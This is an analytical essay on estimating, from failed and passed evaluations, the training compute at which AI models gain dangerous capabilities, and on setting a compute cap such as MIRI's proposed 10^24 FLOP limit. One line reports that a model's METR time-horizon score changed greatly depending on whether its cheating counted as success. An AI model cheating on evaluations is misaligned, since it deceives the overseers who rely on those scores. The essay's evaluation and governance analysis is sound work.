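An analyst who trusts no estimate of an evaluation's sensitivity can count each positive result and treat each negative one as uninformative. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced similar data in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Few people had been tested, and doctors regarded positive tests as almost always right but negative ones as much less reliable. It was therefore easy to find a lower bound on infections but hard to find an upper bound that was both credible and useful. Even with further assumptions, their bounds for Illinois on 6 April 2020 ran from 0.1% to 51.7% of the population.

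Four of the eight models passed, so between 50% and 100% of the tested recipes had the capability at the sizes tested. Stoye's method narrows these bounds if the analyst assumes a range for sensitivity. Dividing the pass rate by each end of that range gives the new bounds, so a sensitivity between 0.6 and 1 puts the share between 50% and 83%.

Manski and Molinari started instead from the chance that a negative result is correct, which they put between 60% and 90%. Stoye objects that this assumes part of the answer. If 10% of tests are positive, their range implies that 19% to 46% of the people tested are infected and that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections. Even if every test were negative, their upper bound on the share infected would still be 40%.

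If an analyst assumed that at least 10% of negative results were false at every size, the estimate would imply that at least 10% of recipes had the capability even at the compute of a 2019 language model. An assumption about the evaluation's sensitivity doesn't imply this.

### The answers on the same data

The table compares the methods on the eight models, assuming no false positives. The occupancy rows also use the invented second round of tests. The upper limits are calculated as if each sensitivity or gap were known exactly.

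| Method | Estimated share with the capability at 10^25.1 | 95% upper limit on the share at 10^23.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity of 0.6 throughout | 0.83 | None |
| Sensitivity of 0.3 for the failure at 10^25.1, 0.9 elsewhere | 1 | 0.70 |
| Occupancy model, model at 10^25.1 fails again | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Occupancy model, model at 10^25.1 passes | 1 | 0.66 |
| Fixed elicitation gap of 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
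| Failures given no weight | 0.5 to 1 | None |

No method gives an estimate below 0.5 at 10^25.1, because missed capabilities can only make the pass rate understate the true share. The size of that gap depends mostly on one failed test, so repeating that test would be more useful than refining the statistics.

### Does the prior decide the result?

One objection is that these methods let analysts choose their answer, and mathematically they do. The estimate at the two middle sizes is 0.5/s for any sensitivity s above one half, so an analyst who wants a low threshold can assume a low s. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, writes that when identification requires an assumption, even infinite data would not determine the answer without it, and often the data can't test the assumption either.

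But treating a failed evaluation as proof that the capability is absent is also a choice of prior, one that puts all its weight on s = 1. That value is hard to believe for many tests, given the gains from larger token budgets. This doesn't justify any other particular value, but an analyst who uses s = 1 should have to defend it with control results, just as they would any other value.

Gustafson studies a compromise prior that gives some weight to the convenient assumption being exactly true and the rest to a wider range of possibilities. In an example about HIV prevalence with missing test results, this prior reduced the typical error by 16% when the assumption was sometimes true and increased it by 12% when it never was.

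The compromise can look better supported than it is. In the HIV example, the data raised the weight on the convenient assumption from 50% to 79%, although the assumption is generally considered untestable. Similarly, if an analyst of the eight models starts with equal weights on s = 1 and s = 0.6 and compares the best fits, the weight on s = 1, a perfect test, rises to 82%. That increase comes from the passes of the three largest models, in which the capability is probably easiest to elicit, so it is poor evidence that the test would detect the capability in a model just past the threshold.

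## Using graded scores instead of pass or fail

The estimates of T so far use only whether each model passed or failed. With a pass mark of 50%, a model that succeeds at 2% of tasks and one that succeeds at 48% both count as failures. Using the success rates themselves can narrow the interval for a threshold, as in this invented example of one recipe at five sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Success rate | Result with a 50% pass mark |
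|---|---|---|
| 10^23.5 | 0% | Negative |
| 10^24.0 | 0% | Negative |
| 10^24.5 | 10% | Negative |
| 10^25.0 | 40% | Negative |
| 10^25.5 | 70% | Positive |

The last column puts the threshold between 10^25 and 10^25.5. The success rate rises by 30 points between those sizes, so a straight line on the log scale crosses 50% at about 10^25.17. Extending a line through the scores at 10^24.5 and 10^25 would have given the same estimate before the developer trained the largest model. This estimate is for the threshold under one elicitation method (T_e), and better elicitation could lower the threshold.

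### Rare successes and partial progress

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten attempts can hardly distinguish it from a model that never succeeds. An evaluator would need 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

One remedy is to repeat the task until the model first succeeds and record the number of attempts. If the first success comes on attempt N, the likelihood is p(1 − p)^(N − 1), where p is the probability of success on each attempt. If the evaluator stops after n failures, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to unsafe outputs and varies the sampling budget by prompt to make better use of a limited total.

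Measuring partial progress takes fewer runs than measuring full completion. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's cyber range The Last Ones does, and a run ends at the first failed step. A model with an 81% chance of passing each step finishes about one run in 1,000 but completes four steps per run on average. A model with a 50% chance finishes about one run in four billion and averages one step. Ten runs of each model would probably include no full completions, but the step counts would usually differ clearly.

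Counting completed steps also lets us estimate the success rate. If the better model completes 41 steps over ten runs, it has passed 41 of the 51 steps it tried, or 80%. Raising that to the power of 32 gives about one success in 1,100 runs, with a 95% interval from a few in a million to about 2%. Ten failed runs alone would only have put the rate below 26%.

That calculation assumes all the steps are equally hard. If the model can't do step 20 at all, it will never finish, however well it does on the first 19. The steps it did complete are still positive results, and each gives a sound upper bound on the compute needed for that step.

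Some graded reports also contain a pass mark. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts succeed. This rule excludes single lucky successes, but a model with a 10% success rate on a task would meet it only 8% of the time. Their measure of reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, covers only tasks within reach, so it would usually leave out this ability too.

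### Time horizons and token budgets

A *time horizon* turns a model's success rates on many tasks into a single task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert, and a model's 50% horizon as the length at which it should succeed half the time. METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if the curve is shallower, it is shorter still.

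AISI estimates 80% horizons for hacking with a similar curve, and has shown how much they depend on the token budget. It fitted penalised logistic regression, which discourages extreme slopes, to success rates at different budgets, counting a success only if the model reached it within the budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

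The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the best models' horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and growth 60% faster would shorten that to 2.9 months.

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a success takes thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. Suppose a model needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. With a limit of 2.5 million, it has five times what it needs for a half-hour task but can't finish a three-hour one, however capable it is. The fitted curve then drops steeply at around 2.5 hours,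 and a reader who doesn't know about the limit will mistake the drop for a lack of ability.

Tokens were probably not the only limit on the horizons AISI measured. The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold when the token budget grew 20-fold. If tokens had been the only limit, the trend between task length and tokens described earlier implies that the horizons would have grown 20- to 70-fold. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated token limits and found that much larger budgets barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Evaluators should therefore check which failed runs ran out of tokens.

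The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, leaving out those who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed doubling times by 10% or more.

### The ceiling

Very capable models create the opposite problem, because they fail too few tasks to show where their ability ends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

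The upper error bars for these models are huge because, if a model never fails at the longest tasks, a horizon of 2,000 hours fits its results about as well as one of 100 hours. The lower limit is also weaker than it looks. If we treat the six tasks as a random sample, passing all six lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that the model can pass more than 61% of such tasks. The model would have to pass 14 tasks without a failure to raise that figure above 80%.

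AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main trend partly because, without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons for the latest models by its usual method. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. The 14-hour estimate at 50 million tokens avoids this understatement but is longer than any task in the suite, so it probably depends heavily on the shape of the curve and the penalty.

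METR's time-horizon estimates depend partly on how it fits its curves. METR (2026) found that a penalty included by mistake had made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also fitted a range of reasonable curves to the results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

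Opus 4.6's results also show how easy tasks can distort the fit. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the 50% point further into task lengths where METR had little data.

The published intervals were already wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. eWEEK (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

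Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. METR (2026) got much tighter intervals for recent models after increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added far longer ones. But models will eventually pass those tasks too, and timing human experts on long tasks is expensive.

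### Regression with a floor and a ceiling

A score of 0% or 100% is a censored measurement of ability. *Censored regression*, also called the tobit model, assumes an underlying score that can go beyond both limits:

y* = a + b log₁₀ C + error.

The recorded score equals y* when y* is between 0 and 100. It is 0 when y* is lower and 100 when y* is higher. In the likelihood, a score between the limits contributes the error's probability density, a score of 0 contributes the probability that y* is at or below 0, and a score of 100 contributes the probability that y* is at or above 100.

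In the table at the start of this section, the three scores above zero lie on a line that rises 60 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The line is below zero at the two smallest sizes, which is consistent with their scores of 0%, so censored regression recovers it. Ordinary regression treats the two zeros as exact and gives a slope of only 36 points. It predicts that the recipe will reach 90% at 10^26.3 FLOP, while censored regression predicts 10^25.8, about a third as much compute.

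The censored model still assumes a straight line. A score of zero doesn't show how far below the floor an AI model is, so that distance can only be estimated by extending the line from models that scored higher. The floor can also be above zero, since a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right.

### Item response models

*Item response models*, which psychologists developed for exams, place AI models and tasks on one scale. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a model of ability a completes a task of difficulty d are a − d. If a model passes every task in an easy suite, the analyst can't get a finite estimate of its ability from that suite alone, but can get one by adding a few harder tasks that the model sometimes fails. The analyst can put the easy and harder tasks on the same scale because other models attempted both.

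This approach can estimate a success rate too small to observe directly. Under a logistic curve, a model that completes half of the tasks at one difficulty should complete about one in 1,000 attempts at tasks 6.9 units harder. The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and a probit curve that nearly matches the logistic one in the middle gives about one in 40,000.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a fuller statistical model to METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve based on how long a task takes humans, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold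 increases.

They also found that in 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and a simple horizon curve gave the right success rates. Their statistical model therefore gives less weight to repeated runs.

Item response scales can combine results from many benchmarks, which helps when no single benchmark covers every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that ability scores estimated this way explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. An analyst could model ability as a function of training compute and estimate the compute at which it reaches the level a dangerous task requires.

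### Time to success

Another option is to estimate how many tokens a model needs to succeed. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) records the smaller of the time to success and the budget, and treats a run that uses up its budget as censored rather than failed. This is right when a model can keep trying until it succeeds, but not when it submits one answer and stops, because a run that has ended with a wrong answer won't succeed later.

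*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) handles this by treating correct and incorrect answers as *competing risks*, where only the first event to happen counts. A run that finishes contributes to the likelihood the rate of its outcome, correct or incorrect, at that point, multiplied by the probability of being unfinished until then. A run that reaches the limit contributes only the probability of being unfinished.

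Suppose that, of 100 runs, 30 end correctly, 40 end incorrectly and 30 reach the limit. The success rate is 30% within the budget, and would be between 30% and 60% with unlimited tokens. An analyst who treated the wrong answers as censored could get a much higher figure for success within the budget. If all 40 wrong answers came before the first correct one, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 30 out of 60, or 50%.

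Jiang and colleagues fitted their model to mathematics questions and used it to predict the chance of at least one success in up to ten attempts. Such predictions have to account for how the chance of success varies between questions. A model with a 10% chance on every question will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts, but a model that always solves 10% of the questions and never solves the rest will still solve only 10%.

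Predicting success beyond the largest budget tested is riskier. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of runs with large budgets from runs with smaller ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, after a model had summarised and cleared its context a few times, its performance on optimisation problems rose no faster than the logarithm of the compute used. If performance on hacking tasks follows the same pattern, extending the early part of a score curve could greatly overestimate what a model would achieve with a larger budget.

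### Tasks that a model may never solve

Time-to-success models often assume that every run would succeed eventually. A *mixture-cure model* drops this assumption. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and will never relapse. Let π be the share of tasks that a model can ever solve, and F(t) the share of those that it solves within t tokens. A task still unsolved at budget c then contributes

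1 − π + π[1 − F(c)] = 1 − πF(c).

The first term covers tasks the model can never solve, and the second covers tasks it would solve with more tokens. If a model has solved 40% of tasks by the limit, π could be 0.4 with F(c) = 1, or 0.8 with F(c) = 0.5. Only the product πF(c) affects the likelihood, which is the same difficulty that sensitivity caused earlier. A curve that has levelled off favours the lower π, but AISI's capture-the-flag curves had not levelled off.

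METR's results suggest that a mixture is realistic. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. But failing every run doesn't prove that a model can never solve a task. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a 39% success rate would fail all six 5% of the time.

*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) combines a mixture-cure model with interval censoring for a different problem, deciding when a cheap AI model should hand an unfinished task to a stronger one. Lei and Huang run both models from the start of each task. If the cheap model fails and the strong one succeeds, another AI system reads the cheap model's run and marks the range of steps, such as 6 to 8, in which a handoff would have helped.

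The threshold in their model is a level of accumulated warning signs, such as repeated or invalid actions. A marked range of steps becomes an interval from L to U on that scale. π is the probability that the strong model succeeds, and F is the distribution of thresholds among the tasks it succeeds on.

| Outcome | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Strong model fails | 1 − π |
| Cheap model fails, strong model succeeds | π[F(U) − F(L)] |
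| Both succeed, warning signs end at level R | π[1 − F(R)] |

Using this model to time the handover solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, while handing over at a fixed step solved 137 at a similar cost.

To adapt the method to training compute, an analyst would replace warning signs with log₁₀ C and let π be the share of recipes that could ever produce the capability. A recipe that failed at log₁₀ C = a and passed at a larger value b would contribute π[F(b) − F(a)] to the likelihood. The "cured" recipes, which could never produce the capability, might include those whose developer had removed all the relevant data.

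The adaptation would lose an important advantage. Lei and Huang observe whether the strong model succeeded, so they know which tasks to put in the first row of the table, though they note that one failure doesn't mean the model could never succeed. Nobody can observe that a recipe would fail at every possible size, so every recipe that hasn't passed contributes 1 − πF(C), and π is again hard to separate from F.

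In the simulations, reversing some of the strong model's results did more damage than moving some of the marked intervals by one step. This suggests that a missed capability may harm threshold estimates more than a slightly wrong compute figure would.

### From scores to a dangerous capability

Graded scores can predict a capability that no model has yet shown only if the trend continues into harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with the time humans take on tasks longer than METR's. A threshold estimated by extending the trend could be too low if long attacks contain an unusually hard step, or too high if they are mostly routine work.

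Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones also assumes that a step is equally hard in both. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this assumption in four experiments with two open-weight models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Multiplying success rates from the short tasks would have overestimated success on the long ones.

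A horizon curve doesn't show whether a model becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Success rates fall with length, but Zhao proves that a curve of the usual shape can arise even if the risk of failure rises within each task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. When a model succeeds in half its runs on tasks of a given length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are equally hard, and 50% of the time if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Interpreting the result as a risk within a task still requires the assumption that Zhao's experiments contradicted.

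The scores must also come from tasks that resemble the dangerous task. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model's time horizon on software tasks is little evidence of its ability to do laboratory work. Even within hacking, a high score on AISI's self-contained tasks is weak evidence that a model could attack a network with active defenders.

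Finally, the elicitation gap has to stay the same along the whole curve. If evaluators elicit small models' capabilities well and large models' badly, the scores will rise too slowly with compute, and the extrapolated threshold will be too high. A smooth curve doesn't rule out this error, because a gap that grows steadily with model size also produces one.

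## Choosing a compute cap from censored evidence

A regulator must choose a single number for a compute cap even though T is uncertain. A cap above T allows developers to train a model with the dangerous capability, while a cap below T prohibits some runs that could not have produced such a model. Because a cap applies to every developer, T here means the threshold for the most efficient recipe that anyone subject to the cap might use.

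### The quantile rule

Suppose each power of ten by which the cap exceeds T costs k times as much as each power of ten by which it falls short. Let F(x) now be the probability, in the regulator's judgement, that log₁₀ T is at or below x. Raising the cap slightly from x adds to the cost at a rate of k if T is already below the cap, and reduces it at a rate of 1 if T is above. At the best cap, the two effects balance:

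k × F(x) = 1 − F(x), so F(x) = 1/(1 + k).

The best cap is therefore the 1/(1 + k) quantile of the distribution of T. With k = 19, it is the 5% quantile, so T has a 5% chance of being below the cap.

Two hypothetical analysts have seen the same evaluation results. The first assumes that a negative result means the model lacks the capability, and believes that log₁₀ T is normally distributed with a mean of 25.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The second allows for missed capabilities, which lowers the mean to 25.0 and raises the standard deviation to 0.5. If each sets the cap at the 5% quantile, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, the first would choose about 10^25.0 FLOP and the second about 10^24.2, nearly seven times lower.

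Most of that difference comes from the wider distribution, which reduces the cap by a factor of 3.8 on top of the factor of 1.8 from the lower mean. The treatment of negative results matters more when a regulator is more worried about setting the cap too high.

| k | Quantile | Cap, negatives at face value | Cap, allowing for missed capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10^25.25 | 10^25.00 | 1.8 |
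| 4 | 20% | 10^25.12 | 10^24.58 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 5% | 10^25.00 | 10^24.18 | 6.7 |
| 99 | 1% | 10^24.90 | 10^23.84 | 12 |

If the second analyst is right, the first analyst's cap has a 50% chance of being above T, not the intended 5%. With k = 19, choosing that cap would add 3.0 to the expected loss, where a cap set one power of ten too low has a loss of 1. Using the second analyst's cap when the first is right would add only 0.8. A regulator who thought both analysts equally likely to be right would choose about 10^24.4, much closer to the second analyst's cap, because nearly all the probability of a very low T comes from the second analyst's wider distribution.

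The rule assumes that exceeding T by a factor of 100 is twice as bad as exceeding it by a factor of 10. If any excess did 19 units of damage, regardless of its size, the two caps would be about 10^24.8 and 10^23.8.

### The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose its limits less formally. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same numbers. A run at 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute.

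MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice mostly as a precaution. Scaling laws can't show how much compute a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would need, because they forecast only how accurately a model predicts text, and they assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the world should brake.

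Evaluation results play a smaller part. MIRI says AI companies have begun to report that they can't rule out that their models substantially help novices develop biological and chemical weapons. It takes this and anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up AI research as signs that current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. But failing to rule out a capability doesn't put a bound on T. Even a confirmed biological capability wouldn't give the limit MIRI needs, because the treaty's main target is superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

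For that capability, all the evidence is negative. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and MIRI judges that today's leading models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The apparent safety of models at that scale gives a rough starting point, and the limit is set at least ten times lower as a precaution. A factor of ten would cover many elicitation gaps, but not the largest in AISI's estimated range of 5 to 20 times. This margin also has to cover improvements in training methods, since MIRI expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect.

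MIRI gives no probabilities, but the two invented analysts show what kind of beliefs would support such a limit. The second would choose 10^24 if k were about 43, while the first would do so only if k were more than 10^16. Justifying the limit therefore requires both caution about consequences and a belief that the negative results leave T very uncertain.

MIRI chose the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, for practical reasons. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. Above it, developers could use only approved techniques, and inspectors could pause a run. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that existing methods can't produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and that secret improvements can't produce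 it with 10^22.

### How quickly a cap goes out of date

A cap becomes too high as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which would lower every threshold ninefold in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the same estimate to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

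Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are mostly higher but vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement a year, again from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which family of Llama models it uses to measure how ability rises with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

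The top of that range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimates that the minimum compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. Its overall forecast is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result depended on a few inefficient models. The author removed two of them and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection, but others remain. The rates for individual score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, and newer models may do better partly because developers train them with benchmarks in mind. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about thirteenfold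 in the following year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure of about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. That figure mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, so it doesn't directly estimate how fast T falls.

The table shows where the second analyst's cap would have to be after two years at different rates, with k still at 19.

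| Annual fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 10^23.2 |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 10^22.6 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 10^22.2 |
| 20-fold | 400-fold | 10^21.6 |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 10^20.6 |

These figures treat the rate as known. If the analyst fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of Epoch AI's estimate and applies the same unknown rate to both years, the cap falls to about 10^21.0, and the first analyst's cap falls to about 10^21.4. The two caps then differ by a factor of only 2.6, because uncertainty about progress outweighs the analysts' disagreement about failed tests. How analysts treat negative results therefore matters most for a cap that regulators revise often.

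A cap might itself slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Catch-up is fast partly because developers distil large models, and a cap would prevent them from making new ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also found that some of the most important innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain over that period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

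That does not show that progress would be slow under a cap of 10^24. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023's leading models, the gains were in the thousands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a lasting limit on compute could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs. Automated research could speed up that work. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress became self-sustaining with a fixed amount of compute in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, and the model does not include limits on training compute.

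The draft treaty deals with falling thresholds by restricting research and letting a technical body revise the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change them immediately for up to thirty days. Barnett points out that lowering the cap can't work forever. If one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governments probably couldn't enforce any limit.

### Objections to a low cap

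The most obvious drawback of a low cap is that it would stop people from building useful models. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would lose a huge amount of value. Under its treaty, people could keep using models trained before the treaty took effect, including those above the limit, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This would preserve most of the benefits people already get from AI but not those of better general models. Someone who puts more weight on those lost benefits should use a smaller k. With k = 4, the second analyst's cap would rise from 10^24.2 to 10^24.6, still well below the first analyst's 10^25.0.

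The argument for a large k is that a dangerous model is hard to undo. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor how people used much smaller clusters. Governments can in principle raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but under the draft treaty either the United States or China could veto an increase, so an overcautious cap might last a long time.

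Critics also object that compute tracks danger only loosely. MIRI agrees but replies that governments need a limit they can apply before training, and that compute would track ability more closely if the treaty also restricted research on algorithms.

That reply makes the cap depend on restricting research, a second, more contentious policy. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but think they are necessary because one invention can undermine a cap with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

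A looser proxy also lowers the cap under the quantile rule. If the second analyst's standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the cap would fall to 10^23.4 and prohibit many more harmless runs. Even at this new best cap, the expected loss would double. A regulator should then lower the cap but also look harder for a better way to identify dangerous training runs.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can verify the beliefs that go into the rule. With a mean of 25.0 and k = 19, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a cap of 10^24.5, fourteen times the cap for a standard deviation of 1.0. Test results may not show which standard deviation is right. As with the choice of sensitivity, we can reject the first analyst's distribution as too narrow and still not know how wide a better one should be.

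The comparison with driving in fog has the same weakness, because it would justify braking at any speed. MIRI avoids even lower limits partly because they would be hard to enforce. A reader of MIRI's explanation on the forum LessWrong thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, but argued that a cap that low would be impractical to enforce, so plans should not depend on it.

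Another reader pointed out that even the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the thresholds of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and warned that policymakers might dismiss it as extreme. Those laws use compute to decide which models face extra rules, not which ones to prohibit. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety and hoped its reasoning would also help current regulators.

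### Which tests would help most

Retesting smaller models would improve the cap more than further tests of the largest ones would. Suppose the second analyst can commission one more test of a model made with the most efficient recipe, and the test never gives a false positive. The analyst's cap starts at 10^24.18, with k = 19. The last column shows how much the test is expected to reduce the loss from choosing the wrong cap.

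| Model tested | Sensitivity | Cap after a failure | Cap after a success | Reduction in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24.5 FLOP | 0.9 | 10^24.55 | 10^23.79 | 33% |
| 10^24.5 FLOP | 0.5 | 10^24.34 | 10^23.79 | 9% |
| 10^25.5 FLOP | 0.9 | 10^24.42 | 10^24.14 | 2% |

The analyst already thinks the model at 10^25.5 probably has the capability, so a success there would hardly move the cap. The model at 10^24.5 is near the low end of the distribution, where the cap must be set. A failure there with strong elicitation would let the regulator more than double the cap, and a success would show that the cap should be much lower. Most of this value would be lost if elicitation were weak.

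Evaluators could start with models whose weights are public. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can retest them with current tools and large token budgets. Probably neither was trained with the most efficient recipe in use today, so a failure would be little evidence about that recipe. But if either model has the capability, the most efficient recipe needs no more training compute than that model used.

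The draft treaty would allow its technical body to run such tests on models trained below the cap and use the results to revise the thresholds. Scher and colleagues also want the body to follow progress in elicitation, since a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable. If the body tested new small models every year, it could measure how fast T was falling for the dangerous capability itself, without relying on general benchmarks.

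The results would be much more useful if evaluators reported each test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects the capability when the model has it. Suppose the model at 10^24.5 fails and the analyst assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 when it is really 0.5. The analyst would set the cap at 10^24.55, which would have about a 12% chance of being above T instead of the intended 5%. Success rates on positive controls, measured with the same token budget, would reveal the mistake.

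Developers would also need to disclose training compute. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, based on public information, spans more than a factor of five, and Moonshot could remove that uncertainty without running another test.
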